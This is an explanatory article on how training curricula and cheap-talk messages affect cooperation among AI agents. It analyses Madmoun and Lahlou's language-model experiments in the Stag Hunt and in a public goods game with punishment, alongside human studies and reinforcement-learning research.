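# Training curricula and communication as routes to cooperation between AI agents

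## Cooperation games, training curricula and cheap talk

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may control a robot, play a video game, or be a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) instructed to take part in an activity. When several agents share an environment, what each one gets depends on what the others do, and they can all end up worse off than necessary. Researchers who study multi-agent cooperation look for ways to prevent this. One approach, developed in machine learning, is to train the agents on a planned sequence of tasks or partners, called a curriculum, so that they learn useful habits before they face the hard problem. Another, from economics, is to let them exchange messages before they act. Which approach helps depends largely on why the agents were failing to cooperate.

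### Three games and their payoffs

Small games with fixed payoffs are a common way to test cooperation because the value of cooperating is easy to calculate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play versions of three classic games.

In their Stag Hunt, four players choose at the same time between hunting stag and hunting hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, while a player who hunts stag gets 0 if anyone else hunts hare. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both stable outcomes, because no player gains by switching alone. Games like this are called coordination games. They have several stable outcomes, and the players' problem is to reach the good one together.

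If each of the three other players independently hunts stag with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. Hunting stag therefore earns 10p³ points on average, while hunting hare always earns 3. Stag has the higher average only when p exceeds about 0.67. It averages 1.25 points when p is 0.5 and 5.12 when p is 0.8. The threshold rises with the size of the group. With the same payoffs, it would be 0.3 for one partner and about 0.84 for seven.

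In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore scores more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

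The public goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and puts any number of them into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they gave anything. A player who contributes c tokens ends the round with

20 − c + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added up).

A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group and 0.4 to its giver. Each player gets 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if no one gives anything. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give all of theirs, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

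Confidence that the others will contribute does not make contributing worthwhile in this game. If the other three players contribute everything, a player ends with 32 tokens by giving everything and 44 by keeping everything. If the other three give nothing, the figures are 8 and 20. Giving everything leaves the player 12 tokens worse off in both cases and in every case between them, so there is no confidence threshold like the 0.67 in the Stag Hunt.

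In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) distinguish two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed applies when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, and fear applies when mutual defection yields more than cooperating alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives and the Stag Hunt has only fear, but Leibo and colleagues count both games as social dilemmas. Madmoun and Lahlou treat the Stag Hunt as a coordination game, which leaves "social dilemma" for games in which each player gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate. The narrower usage is more useful because reassurance can remove fear but not greed.

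Repetition weakens a social dilemma somewhat. A contribution in one round may encourage others to contribute in the next, although the original argument against contributing applies again in the last round if the players know which round that is. Madmoun and Lahlou's hardest game lasts ten rounds and also has a punishment stage. Once the contributions are public, a player can spend tokens to fine another, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, so the others can cancel that gain by spending 4 between them. But each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by 4, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target.

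### Learning beside other learners

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In Q-learning, a common version, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore alternatives. Early in training, nearly all its choices are random. The agents of Leibo and colleagues started by choosing at random every time and gradually reduced this to one time in ten.

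*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides research on cooperation by how the designer assigns rewards among agents. When all agents receive the same team score, they have no conflict of interest, but the score doesn't show which agent's action earned it. Self-interested agents each receive their own payoff, which is easier to learn from but reintroduces social dilemmas.

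Under either arrangement the partners are learning too. The Q-learning update works best when the same action in the same situation keeps having the same consequences, and a partner that is changing its behaviour breaks that condition. In the Stag Hunt, for example, all four learners choose at random at the start, so stag earns 1.25 on average and hare earns 3. Each learner drifts toward hare, which is correct given its experience but makes stag an even worse choice for the other three. Relative overgeneralization is the term for learners settling on a safe but worse action because the best one fails with partners who act at random.

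A designer could instead train one central learner over all the agents' combined actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) simulated robots that carry pellets through a narrow tunnel. With five actions per robot, eight robots have 390,625 joint actions at every step. Training each robot separately avoids this problem, but each robot must then learn while its partners' behavior keeps changing. Three independent learners delivered 99 pellets per episode, while eight jammed the tunnel and delivered 35.

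### What a curriculum can vary

The name "curriculum learning" comes from *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which traced the idea to a 1993 study of grammar learning by Jeffrey Elman and to the shaping of animal behaviour. In one experiment, a neural network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles, but trained first on the easier special cases of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when it spent half of the maximum training time on the easy images. A network trained on both sets of images from the beginning did worse, so the extra examples alone cannot explain the gain.

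That network was trained without partners. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes curriculum learning for agents that act. The earlier stages of the curriculum are called source tasks, and the task the agent is ultimately meant to learn is the target task. The paper's example is Quick Chess, which starts children on a 5×5 board with only pawns, then adds the king, and continues until they are playing full chess. Something learned in one stage has to carry over to the next. Often this is the table or network of value estimates, which the agent uses to start the next task instead of random numbers.

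A training curriculum for cooperating agents can vary the reward or the number of agents. In *CURO*, Shi, Liu and Peng (2022) used simulated predators that lose points when one of them tries to catch the prey alone, and made the source tasks by shrinking that penalty. Aina and Ha trained two robots together and then added one at a time, freezing the behaviour of those already trained so that only the new robot was learning. The robots could also sense traces that others left in the environment. Teams of five still got stuck with the traces alone, but adding the staged training stopped them from clogging the tunnel, partly because some robots learned to stay idle. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) increases the number of agents faster, doubling the team at each stage by cloning every member. All the agents keep learning, so each must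 still adapt to changes in the others, but they start from competent behaviour.

A curriculum can also change an agent's partners and opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), flying racers first practise among opponents they can neither see nor hit, then race against visible, solid ones. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that chooses the other player and the environment together, since an opponent may be hard in one environment and easy in another.

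Finally, a curriculum can change the game itself. Madmoun and Lahlou's full curriculum started with a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, followed by a four-player one, a public goods game, and then a game with punishment. But a habit that is right in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma may be wrong in a ten-round game with fines. Narvekar and colleagues call it negative transfer when training on a source task hurts performance on the target task. Starting with a smaller penalty or a smaller team mostly avoids this problem, because the predators should catch the prey together at every stage, whatever the penalty.

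A curriculum also takes time to train on and effort to design, and published comparisons differ in how much of this they count. A comparison can count only the learning on the target task, add the time spent on source tasks, or also add the work of designing the curriculum. A method that looks fast by the first measure can look slow by the third. Narvekar and colleagues note that most curricula in reinforcement learning were made by hand, which makes the design effort hard to measure, and that researchers have usually left it out.

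### Cheap talk

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs." Sending a message changes no payoff, and the sender remains free to do something else afterwards. A message can have an effect only by changing what the listener expects.

Their simplest example is two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Without talking, they may miss each other, or meet at the station because it is the obvious place. One message from either of them ("I'm off to Eatery 2") is enough to coordinate them, since the speaker has no reason to lie and the listener wants to go to the same place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate should achieve nothing, because both the player who makes it and a player who fully believes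 it still earn more by defecting.

The earlier arithmetic gives the same division between games. In the Stag Hunt, a message can matter by raising each player's estimate of the probability that the others will hunt stag above 0.67, though theorists disagree about whether players should believe a self-interested hunter's announcement. In a single round of the public goods game, contributing would still earn a player 12 tokens less than not contributing, even if a message made that player certain that the others would contribute.

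This reasoning assumes that players care only about the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin themselves cite studies in which people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game, wanting to cooperate if the other player does. Madmoun and Lahlou cite research that finds language models also depart from strict payoff maximization in human-like ways, so talk may influence them even in games where the theory predicts it would have no effect. The theory also assumes a common language, which language models have but reinforcement learners that start from nothing lack. For those learners, a message is at first an arbitrary signal.

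### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

The word "training" refers to two different procedures in this field. One is reinforcement learning, which gradually changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many attempts. These changes remain in the network after training. In Aina and Ha's tunnel experiment, learning typically began to converge after about 200 episodes of 5,000 steps each, and training a single robot from scratch took around twelve hours.

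A language model's output also depends on its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, so new text can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Madmoun and Lahlou's curriculum worked entirely this way. After each game, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.1, received the records of play and a request for two or three sentences of strategic advice. The experimenters put that advice at the start of the players' prompts for the next game. Such an in-context lesson is easy to produce and anyone can read it, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt, and there is no reward signal to correct a player that applies it badly.

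That makes the curriculum closer to a briefing than to practice. Madmoun and Lahlou list the lack of fine-tuning, meaning further training of the weights, as one limitation of their study. A sequence of games that fails as written advice might still work as training, and the success of staged training in reinforcement learning is weak evidence that written lessons will help. A language model receives both lessons and cheap talk as text in its prompt, but the lessons are about past games, while cheap talk comes from another player and is about the current round.

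### Counting cooperation and counting payoffs

The usual measure of success is the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. A stricter group rate is the share of rounds in which every player cooperates. The two can differ widely. For example, if four players each independently hunt stag 80% of the time, all four do so in about 41% of rounds.

Neither rate measures what the players earned. When three players hunt stag and one hunts hare, 75% of the choices are cooperative but the group earns 3 points in total, whereas it earns 12 when all four hunt hare and the cooperation rate is zero. Average payoffs, in turn, don't show how earnings are divided. In the public goods game, when one player free rides and the other three contribute fully, the average payoff is 29 tokens, not far below the 32 of full cooperation, but the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

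Punishment makes the contribution rate an even less reliable guide to payoffs, because it can raise contributions while destroying tokens. When Madmoun and Lahlou added cheap talk to their public goods game with punishment, the contribution rate rose from 48% to 71% and the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. If those payoffs are totals over the game's ten rounds, four players who never contributed or punished would have ended with 200 tokens each, more than the average with or without cheap talk.

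## One-word messages in a four-player Stag Hunt

Cheap talk should help in the Stag Hunt, because players there fail to cooperate out of fear rather than greed. Madmoun and Lahlou tested it on four language models from 2024: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The models played three rounds with the payoffs described earlier, in which a joint stag hunt earns each player 10 points and hunting hare always earns 3. They played one version without communication and another in which each player first broadcast a single word of its choice, and all the players saw the four words before choosing what to hunt.

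Madmoun and Lahlou also varied the make-up of the groups. A mixed group had one model from each of the four families. Other groups, which they call coalitions, contained pairs of models from the same family. Each model had to write out its reasoning before it named an action, and a temperature setting of 0.7 left some randomness in the answers. (Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest next word.)

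### Cooperation rates and payoffs

The mixed groups never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 96.7% of the time with them. Same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% of the time with them.

With messages, players in the same-family groups finished with 30.0 ± 0.0 points. The maximum is 10 points in each of three rounds, so every player got the highest possible score in every game. Without messages, the mixed groups averaged at most 9 points per player, the score for hunting hare in all three rounds. If 96.7% is the share of rounds in which all four players hunted stag, the mixed groups averaged about 29 points with messages.

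The 52.2% without messages is harder to explain. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family share habits, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways. The prompts identify players only by number, so a model could not have identified others from its family and trusted them for that reason. Shared habits might still help, since two models that reason alike will often make the same choice.

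Another possibility is that one of the four families always hunted hare when messages were not allowed. Every mixed group contains that family, so every mixed group would fail. If the coalitions paired two families at a time, half of the possible pairings would exclude that family, and the success rate would be near 50% even if members of the same family had no special tendency to cooperate. This is speculation, but it would explain both of the no-message results. Madmoun and Lahlou report that the families earned different payoffs, so they did not all play alike.

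### Two versions of the same result

Madmoun and Lahlou also reported a much smaller rise in the mixed groups for this experiment, from 0% to 48.3%, in the first preprint and in the abstract published in March 2026 by EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In a revision of the preprint from the same month, they reported a rise from 0% to 96.7%.

| Group | Silent | With messages (earlier) | With messages (revised) |
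|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed families | 0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Same-family pairs | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

The cooperation rates with messages doubled between the two versions of the paper, while the rates without messages stayed the same. The payoff for same-family pairs is 30.0 ± 0.0 in both versions, which fits only the revised rate. If those groups had hunted stag together in half of the rounds and hare in the other half, they would have averaged 19.5 points. The paper's payoffs therefore show that the earlier cooperation rate was wrong.

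The cause was probably a counting error, although this is inferred from the numbers and the prompts. In the version with messages, each player responds twice per round, first with a word and then with a hunting choice, and the required answer format labels both responses an "action". A script that divided the number of stag choices by the number of recorded actions would halve the rate in the conditions with messages without changing it in the others.

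The percentages support the same conclusion. If each condition had 30 games, as in the curriculum half of the paper, it had 90 rounds. Then 52.2% is 47 rounds and 96.7% is 87. No whole number of rounds out of 90 gives 48.3%, but 87 out of 180 does.

In the earlier figures, messages seemed to lower cooperation slightly among same-family pairs, from 52.2% to 50.0%, while raising their payoff to the maximum. Madmoun and Lahlou proposed a strange explanation, that messages made attempts at cooperation succeed without making them more frequent. This explanation is still in the revised paper's appendix, but it doesn't fit the revised figures, which are the ones to use and show cooperation rising from 52.2% to 100%.

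### How "stag" became the signal

The players soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in rounds where they cooperated. Some models began with "together", "cooperate" or "hunt". Madmoun and Lahlou think these words worked less well because they do not point directly to an action. "Hunt", for example, appeared in both options, "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare".

The evidence for that ranking of words is thin. On the revised figures, nearly every round with messages succeeded, which leaves only a few failures for comparing good and bad words. More than a quarter of the messages in successful rounds were something other than "stag", so the models may have needed only some sign of goodwill from the others, with "stag" as the most natural way to give it.

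### What else differed between the conditions

Adding a message stage changed the instructions as well as the information available to the players. Before choosing a word, each agent read that its message should "help you coordinate with others to achieve the best outcome for yourself". It then had to work out which word would convince the others to coordinate with it. The silent players were told to analyse the history, "the risk of coordination failure", the potential reward and what the other three would do, but read nothing about trying to coordinate. Reading about the risk of failure may make a model more inclined to hunt hare.

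Some other differences in wording should have favored cooperation in the silent game. Players in the message version had to consider whether the four words they saw were a trick, which should have made them more suspicious. The template for the silent game also specified ten rounds, although the experiment lasted three, while the message templates gave no number. If that had any effect, it should have helped the silent players, since trying stag early is more worthwhile when there are more rounds in which to benefit. Both versions described everyone hunting stag as the best collective outcome and hare as the safe, low-risk one, so those labels cannot explain the gap.

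The experiment cannot separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the instructions, although wording alone seems unlikely to have taken the mixed groups from 0% to 96.7%. If each prompt went to the model as a fresh request, the sentence about coordinating was no longer in the prompt when the model chose what to hunt, and could have influenced the choice only through the words the players had sent. It would help to test a silent group whose prompt contained the same sentence, and a group that exchanged words without being told what the words were for. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a follow-up with false signals, uses the same instruction in its message prompt and so has the same problem.

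### When a message deserves belief

Messages can only help if the players have some reason to believe them. In game theory, however, ignoring all messages is always consistent with rational play. If listeners ignore every message, speakers have no reason to make their messages informative, so listeners are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium and regard it as absurd between people who share a language. They think a listener starts from the literal meaning of the words and then asks whether the speaker has a reason to mislead.

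They propose two tests for an announcement about what the speaker will do. A message is *self-committing* if, once the listener believes it, the speaker wants to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. "I'm off to Eatery 2", from the dinner example, passes both tests, while a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both.

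The Stag Hunt lies between these cases, and the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk would achieve nothing there. In his version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. An announcement of "stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signaling, because a hunter who has decided on rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, which raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of hunter would therefore announce "stag", and the listener learns nothing from it.

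In this version, if q is the probability that the other hunter chooses stag, the average payoff is 9q for hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) for hunting rabbits. Stag is better only when q exceeds 7/8, so a hunter needs to be quite confident that the other will choose it too. Farrell and Rabin recognize the strength of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talking would help a lot in getting both hunters to choose stag.

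Aumann's objection depends on the rabbit hunter's extra point, and Madmoun and Lahlou's game has no such bonus. A hare hunter there gets 3 points whatever the others do, so gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Someone who intends to hunt stag needs all the others to join, and gains 10 points if they do. Announcing stag is therefore self-committing and nearly self-signaling.

A player who plans to hunt hare has no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth either. It might say "stag" anyway, which would make the word weaker evidence. Even a very small preference for honesty would prevent this. Repetition adds a practical reason to be honest, because a player who says "stag" in the first round and hunts hare will be harder to believe in the second. The exception is a player who wants to finish ahead of the others, who has a motive to lie because a false "stag" could leave them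 with 0 and the liar with 3. Madmoun and Lahlou instructed players to maximize their own score, which gives no credit for finishing ahead.

The messages also don't need to be perfectly reliable. If three players announce "stag" and each announcement independently has a 0.75 chance of being right, the fourth player can act on them, because 0.75 is above the earlier threshold of 0.67.

### What happens when people play

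In experiments with people playing a two-player game of this kind, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) found in *Communication in Coordination Games* that announcements from both players led to the better outcome, while an announcement from only one did not always do so. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, cites a 1994 chapter by the same team in which pairs coordinated on the better outcome 90% of the time when both players sent messages, 53% when one did, and almost never when neither did.

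Crawford describes the messages as reassurance. A player who announces "stag" and hears nothing back still doesn't know what the other will do, so both must speak to remove the doubt. This favours the arrangement in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, where all four players send messages. A single speaker would have left every listener guessing about two other players. In other games, a second speaker can reduce coordination. When two people want to meet but prefer different places, Crawford reports coordination rates of 95% with one speaker and 55% with two, because simultaneous announcements often conflict. In the Stag Hunt everyone prefers the same outcome, so four players can speak at once without this problem.

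In Cooper and colleagues' Stag Hunt, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's, the safe choice pays the same whatever the other player does. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared a game of that type with one that had Aumann's payoffs. They recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, and each played ten rounds against ten different opponents. In half the sessions, players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing that they were free to choose something else.

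When the safe choice paid a fixed amount, announcements raised the share of pairs reaching the better outcome from 2% to 70%. With Aumann's payoffs, they raised it only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Players in both games made similar announcements, mostly in favour of the risky choice. When both players in a pair had announced the risky choice, they went on to make it more than 96% of the time with the fixed safe payoff, but less than half of the time with Aumann's payoffs. In Aumann's game, announcements also increased mismatched choices from 27% to 47% of pairs.

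The payoff difference thus affected how much the messages helped, though it had no significant effect without them. Clark and colleagues take this as support for Aumann, although communication still had some effect where Aumann's argument predicts none. Other evidence is more favorable to Farrell and Rabin. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2000 experiment by Gary Charness in which one-way messages produced substantial coordination in a Stag Hunt. They conclude that the size of the effect is disputed, but that communication consistently improves coordination.

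Like the people in the fixed-payoff game, the language models almost never succeeded without messages and often succeeded with them. Their 96.7% is higher than either human figure, even though four players had to agree instead of two. The comparison is loose because the models kept the same partners for three rounds, while Clark and colleagues gave their volunteers a new opponent each time. Madmoun and Lahlou also stated the payoffs in every prompt. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, a human Stag Hunt experiment, the students had to infer the payoffs from repeated play, and communication still increased cooperation.

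Ellingsen and Östling propose an explanation for why reassurance works. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player acts at random and tells the truth about it, a level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. In the four-player game, the model predicts that cooperation fails completely when players can't send messages. Level-1 players expect the other three to choose at random, so they hunt hare. Level-2 players expect the others to hunt hare, so they do the same, as do players at every higher level.

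Messages break this chain because level-1 players believe them. In the two-player version with one speaker, a level-2 speaker expects to be believed, so it announces "stag" and has every reason to play it. With Aumann's payoffs, Ellingsen and Östling find that two players who reason at least two steps always coordinate on stag, whether one or both of them speak. The mixed groups' 0% and 96.7% fit this account well. The 52.2% that same-family pairs reached without messages does not, unless those models expected better than random play from their partners.

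Madmoun and Lahlou's models never faced the temptation that broke so many agreements in Manchester. They would face it if a hare hunter earned 4 points instead of 3 when the other three hunt stag. Everyone hunting stag would still be stable and best for all four, but a player planning to hunt hare would have a reason to broadcast "stag".

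## Lessons from simpler games in a public goods game with punishment

Reassurance was enough in the Stag Hunt, but it should not be in the public goods game, where a player earns more by free riding whatever the others do. Madmoun and Lahlou chose this kind of game to test a curriculum, with the ten-round version with fines and a multiplier of 1.6 as the target task.

The players were the same four models as in the Stag Hunt, one from each family, and the experimenters shuffled their seats in every trial. They tested whether advice drawn from simpler games would help in this harder one, and found that it lowered the models' earnings.

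### Four conditions

Each of the four conditions had 30 trials. The control group played the target game without preparation. Players in the full curriculum first played a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game without punishment. In the "direct precursor" condition, players played only the public goods game without punishment before the target game. The "scrambled" condition changed the order of the games to test whether the progression from simple to complex mattered or any exposure to the games was enough.

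The lessons Claude Opus 4.1 drew from the preparatory games accumulated in the players' prompts, so players in the full curriculum began the target game with three lessons.

The control group earned the most, averaging 211.7 tokens per player over the ten rounds. The full curriculum produced the lowest average, 153.6, which is 27.4% less. The other two conditions averaged 199.0 and 182.0. Contributions were highest in the control group and declined fastest under the full curriculum, and the gap between those two groups widened over the game. Trials varied a lot in the groups that had received lessons.

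The scrambled condition may not have isolated the effect of order. One of its transcripts labels the target game as stage 3, but it was the fourth game in the full curriculum. If the label is right, scrambled players had one fewer preparatory game and one fewer lesson.

### Payoffs below universal defection

Without fines, each player ends the game with 200 tokens if nobody contributes and 320 if everyone contributes everything. The control group averaged 211.7, only about a tenth of the way from 200 to 320. All three groups with lessons averaged less than the 200 tokens each of the four players would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

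Low contributions cannot explain an average below 200. A contributed token costs its giver 1 and returns 1.6 to the group, so each one adds 0.6 to the group's total. Only fines destroy tokens. If the average player contributes C tokens over the whole game and spends F tokens on fines, the average payoff is

200 + 0.6C − 4F.

The group loses a total of 4 tokens for each token a player spends on fines. For the average to be 153.6, players must have spent at least 11.6 tokens each on fines, and more if anyone contributed.

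The formula doesn't show how much of the 58-token gap between the full curriculum and the control group came from fines. If both groups fined equally, the players given the full curriculum must have contributed about 97 fewer tokens each than the control players, nearly half of everything they received. That is possible, given how quickly their contributions fell, but heavier fines and a smaller drop in contributions would fit the averages as well.

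Players seem to have fined some average contributors, which gives nobody a reason to contribute more. In the last round of one control game, Qwen contributed nothing, reasoning that the others had fined it heavily in earlier rounds even though it had given about as much as the average player.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found a similar problem in nearly the same game. Each group consisted of four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model, tested at six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a punishment stage raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, players who contributed more received more fines. At two of those sizes, this happened in the first round, when there were no earlier fines to retaliate for. Only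 the largest model clearly tended to fine low contributors.

Teo also replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" while keeping the costs the same, and found no consistent difference, so the models' trouble with fines does not seem to come from the hostile sound of the word. Madmoun and Lahlou's Qwen player was a larger model of the same generation. However, it played beside three other models and had to write out its reasoning, while Teo's prompts asked only for a number.

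### Learned pessimism

Madmoun and Lahlou call the harm done by the curriculum "learned pessimism". In all three preparatory games, a player looking only at the current round does best by defecting. The games were also so short that Claude wrote mainly about the last round.

In the first trial, for example, the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated until the final round and then defected. Claude advised future players either to cooperate unconditionally or to "defect from round 1 to avoid being the sole cooperator". After the four-player version, it wrote that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". After the public goods game, it concluded that without punishment or communication "immediate defection is optimal".

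This was poor advice even for the games it came from. Claude saw cooperation break down at the end and recommended giving up the profitable earlier rounds. Two players who cooperate for two rounds and both defect in the third get 7 points each, while two who defect from the start get 3. In the four-player game, one round in which everyone cooperates earns each player 9 points, which under the published payoffs equals three rounds of universal defection.

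Claude did limit the scope of the lessons, tying the first two to "ultra-short" games of three rounds and the third to games without punishment. The target game lasted ten rounds and had punishment, so players who attended to those limits would have ignored much of the advice. Teo observed something similar when varying how long the game would last. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but telling them explicitly that they were in the final round did not make them defect. They seemed to respond to the general type of game and miss details of the one they were playing. The resemblance is only partial, because Madmoun and Lahlou's players did notice the final round and often defected in it.

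Some of the pessimism may have come from the experimenters' instructions to Claude. The template contained the cooperation rate, the average payoff, a description of the players' behaviour and a request for specific guidance for "future games". It did not mention that the next game might be longer or include fines. It also had sample lessons, one of which was that "silent cooperation strategies that work in 2-player games fail at scale". Players in the target game could not talk, so this sample already discouraged cooperation in the kind of game they were about to play.

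The players' reasoning is weaker evidence for learned pessimism than Claude's lessons are. In the last round of a two-player game, Mixtral defected because "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". That reasoning is sound for a last round, and Mixtral had not yet received any lesson. To illustrate a misapplied lesson, Madmoun and Lahlou quote a Qwen player from the direct precursor condition. The player chose not to spend 10 tokens fining someone who had contributed 10 when the average was 13, because it was "more beneficial to maintain a high payoff" and save punishment for later. The quoted reasoning doesn't refer to any lesson, and the group had just contributed 65% of its tokens, which isn't a pessimistic start. Final-round defection was common in every condition, including the control group, so it can't explain why the curriculum did worse.

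### Neutral lessons

Another test gives stronger evidence that the lessons lowered payoffs. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the strategic lessons with neutral ones, the average payoff was 251.1 tokens, almost 100 more than under the full curriculum and 39 more than in the control group. If the sequence of games had caused the loss, changing the lessons would not have removed it.

The design made this outcome likely. According to the published prompts, a player in the target game received the rules, the history of that game and the accumulated lessons, so the earlier games could affect its behaviour only through the lessons. Players with neutral lessons were in almost the same position as the control group, apart from some extra text, and should have earned about the same. They earned 39 tokens more, which is harder to explain.

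Chance might be enough to explain the lower payoffs after the curricula. The target game without lessons or messages appears twice in the results, as the control group for the curricula and as the baseline for an experiment with messages. The average payoff was 211.7 tokens in the control group and 184.4 in the baseline. If the set-ups were otherwise identical, two runs of the same condition differed by 27 tokens, almost half the apparent effect of the full curriculum. Measured against the lower baseline, the full curriculum reduced the average payoff by 17%, and the two milder curricula did negligible harm. The evidence that the strategic lessons hurt is therefore reasonably good for the full curriculum and weak for the other two.

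The reported cooperation rate for the neutral lesson is 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the average payoff of 251.1. Fines can only lower payoffs, so players must have contributed an average of at least 85 tokens each over the game, or about 43% of the endowment. The rate therefore cannot be the share of tokens contributed. It may count only full contributions, or only those above half of the endowment.

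This could also affect the lessons, because the data given to Claude included cooperation rates. Its third lesson describes a "rapid collapse from 50% to 0% cooperation" in the public goods game. If that rate was calculated in the same way, players may still have been contributing eight or nine tokens each at the point Claude described as 0% cooperation. This is a guess, but anyone repeating the experiment could check it by giving Claude the raw contributions.

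In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on models' records of past play. Copies of the same model played repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and in many cases they cooperated less when they could see more of the history. In a two-player trust game, the experimenters showed players 80 past rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The amount of history was the same, so its content must have made the difference. Invented cooperation is more encouraging than a neutral lesson, but both experiments show that text about the past can strongly affect a model's next move.

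Liu and colleagues also found that written reasoning could reduce cooperation. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. The same model was among Madmoun and Lahlou's players, who had to write out their reasoning before every move. This requirement may have increased the influence of the discouraging lessons, though nobody has tested the lessons without it.

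### Messages in the same game

In the Stag Hunt, cheap talk had taken the mixed groups from no cooperation to almost complete cooperation. In the public goods game with punishment, it raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff by about 31%.

If these percentages are shares of the players' tokens, the payoff formula gives the cost of the fines:

| Average per player over ten rounds | Without messages | With messages |
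|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 96 | 142 |
| Payoff before fines | 257.6 | 285.2 |
| Loss from fines | 73.2 | 157.7 |
| Final payoff | 184.4 | 127.5 |

By this estimate, with messages each player gained about 28 more tokens from the pot but lost about 85 more to fines. Players with messages spent about 3.9 tokens per round on fining each other, compared with about 1.8 for those without. The exact amounts depend on how the experimenters measured contributions, but the groups with messages finished 72.5 tokens per player below 200, so they must have lost at least that much to fines on any measure.

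In theory, messages alone should not raise contributions in a single round, but a player who expects a fine for giving too little may prefer to give. Messages might also set a standard for the group. Players who announce cooperation and then hold back would be obvious targets for fines, which would explain why contributions and fines rose together. Testing this would require running the same ten-round game with messages but no punishment stage, and recording whether the players fined in the version with punishment had broken their word.

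Communication looks more helpful in experiments with people. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 participants and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. For each set of rules, they compared a game with punishment to one without it. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the earnings of a group that contributes nothing and 1 is the earnings of a group that contributes everything.

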